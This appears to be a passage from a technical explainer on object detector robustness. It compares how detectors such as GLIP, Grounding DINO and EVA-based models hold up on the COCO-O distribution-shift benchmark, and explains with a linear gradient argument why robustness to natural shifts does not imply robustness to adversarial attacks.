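Mao and colleagues single out GLIP and FIBER, another detector pretrained on images and text, as especially effective on COCO-O. They credit large-scale pretraining for the best results but warn that the pretraining data may have included cartoons, sketches and similar images. In that case, the distribution shift is smaller for GLIP than for a detector trained only on photographs.

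*Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors* applied the same formula, with its 0.45 slope, to Grounding DINO, OWL-ViT and YOLO-World without training them on COCO. The accuracy of all three varied considerably when image quality or style changed, so text prompts and large-scale pretraining did not make them immune to such changes.

Two features of that test make it hard to compare these detectors with DETR. First, the prompt listed the classes present in each image, so the detectors did not have to reject absent classes. Second, the 0.45 slope comes from detectors trained on COCO, which gives them an advantage on COCO that they lose on COCO-O. A detector without that training has less of an advantage to lose. If fine-tuning raised its COCO score from 40 to 60 and left its COCO-O score at 30, its effective robustness would fall from 12 to 3, although it would perform just as well on the shifted images.

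### Why robustness to shifts does not imply robustness to attacks

COCO-O measures average accuracy on images that people made for other purposes, while an attack searches for the worst change to each image within a budget. A detector can do well on average even if a few specific changes ruin it, because ordinary images almost never contain them.

A linear approximation shows how large the difference can be. Let $g_j$ be the gradient of an object's score with respect to colour value $j$, and let every colour value change by $\epsilon$. An attacker can choose the direction of each change, while noise chooses it at random. The changes in the score are then

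$$\text{attack: }\ \epsilon\sum_j|g_j|,\qquad \text{random noise, typically: }\ \epsilon\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}$$

If all gradients have the same size, the attack is stronger than random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of colour values. A photograph of 800 by 1,056 pixels has about 2.5 million colour values, so the factor is about 1,600. Real gradients are uneven and networks aren't linear, which reduces the factor, but most of the noise still cancels out while the attacker's changes add up. Natural shifts are more structured than noise, but they don't follow a detector's gradients either.

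Detectors built on EVA, a backbone with about a billion parameters, show the same gap. One ranked first on COCO-O among the detectors that Mao and colleagues tested, but the vanishing variant of AFOG reduced an EVA detector to 4.1 mAP.

Robustness to attacks doesn't guarantee robustness to distribution shifts either, but the evidence for detectors is thin. Mao and colleagues tested RobustDet, a defended SSD, which scored 31.0 on COCO and 13.7 on COCO-O, against 42.0 and 18.7 for an ordinary SSD. (These are probably AP50 scores, since an SSD is unlikely to match DETR's mAP of 42.0.) Both versions kept about 44 percent of their COCO score on COCO-O, so the defence lowered accuracy on both datasets but barely changed the relative drop. Since RobustDet later failed against an attack with smaller steps, this result doesn't show how a detector with lasting adversarial robustness would perform on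 COCO-O.
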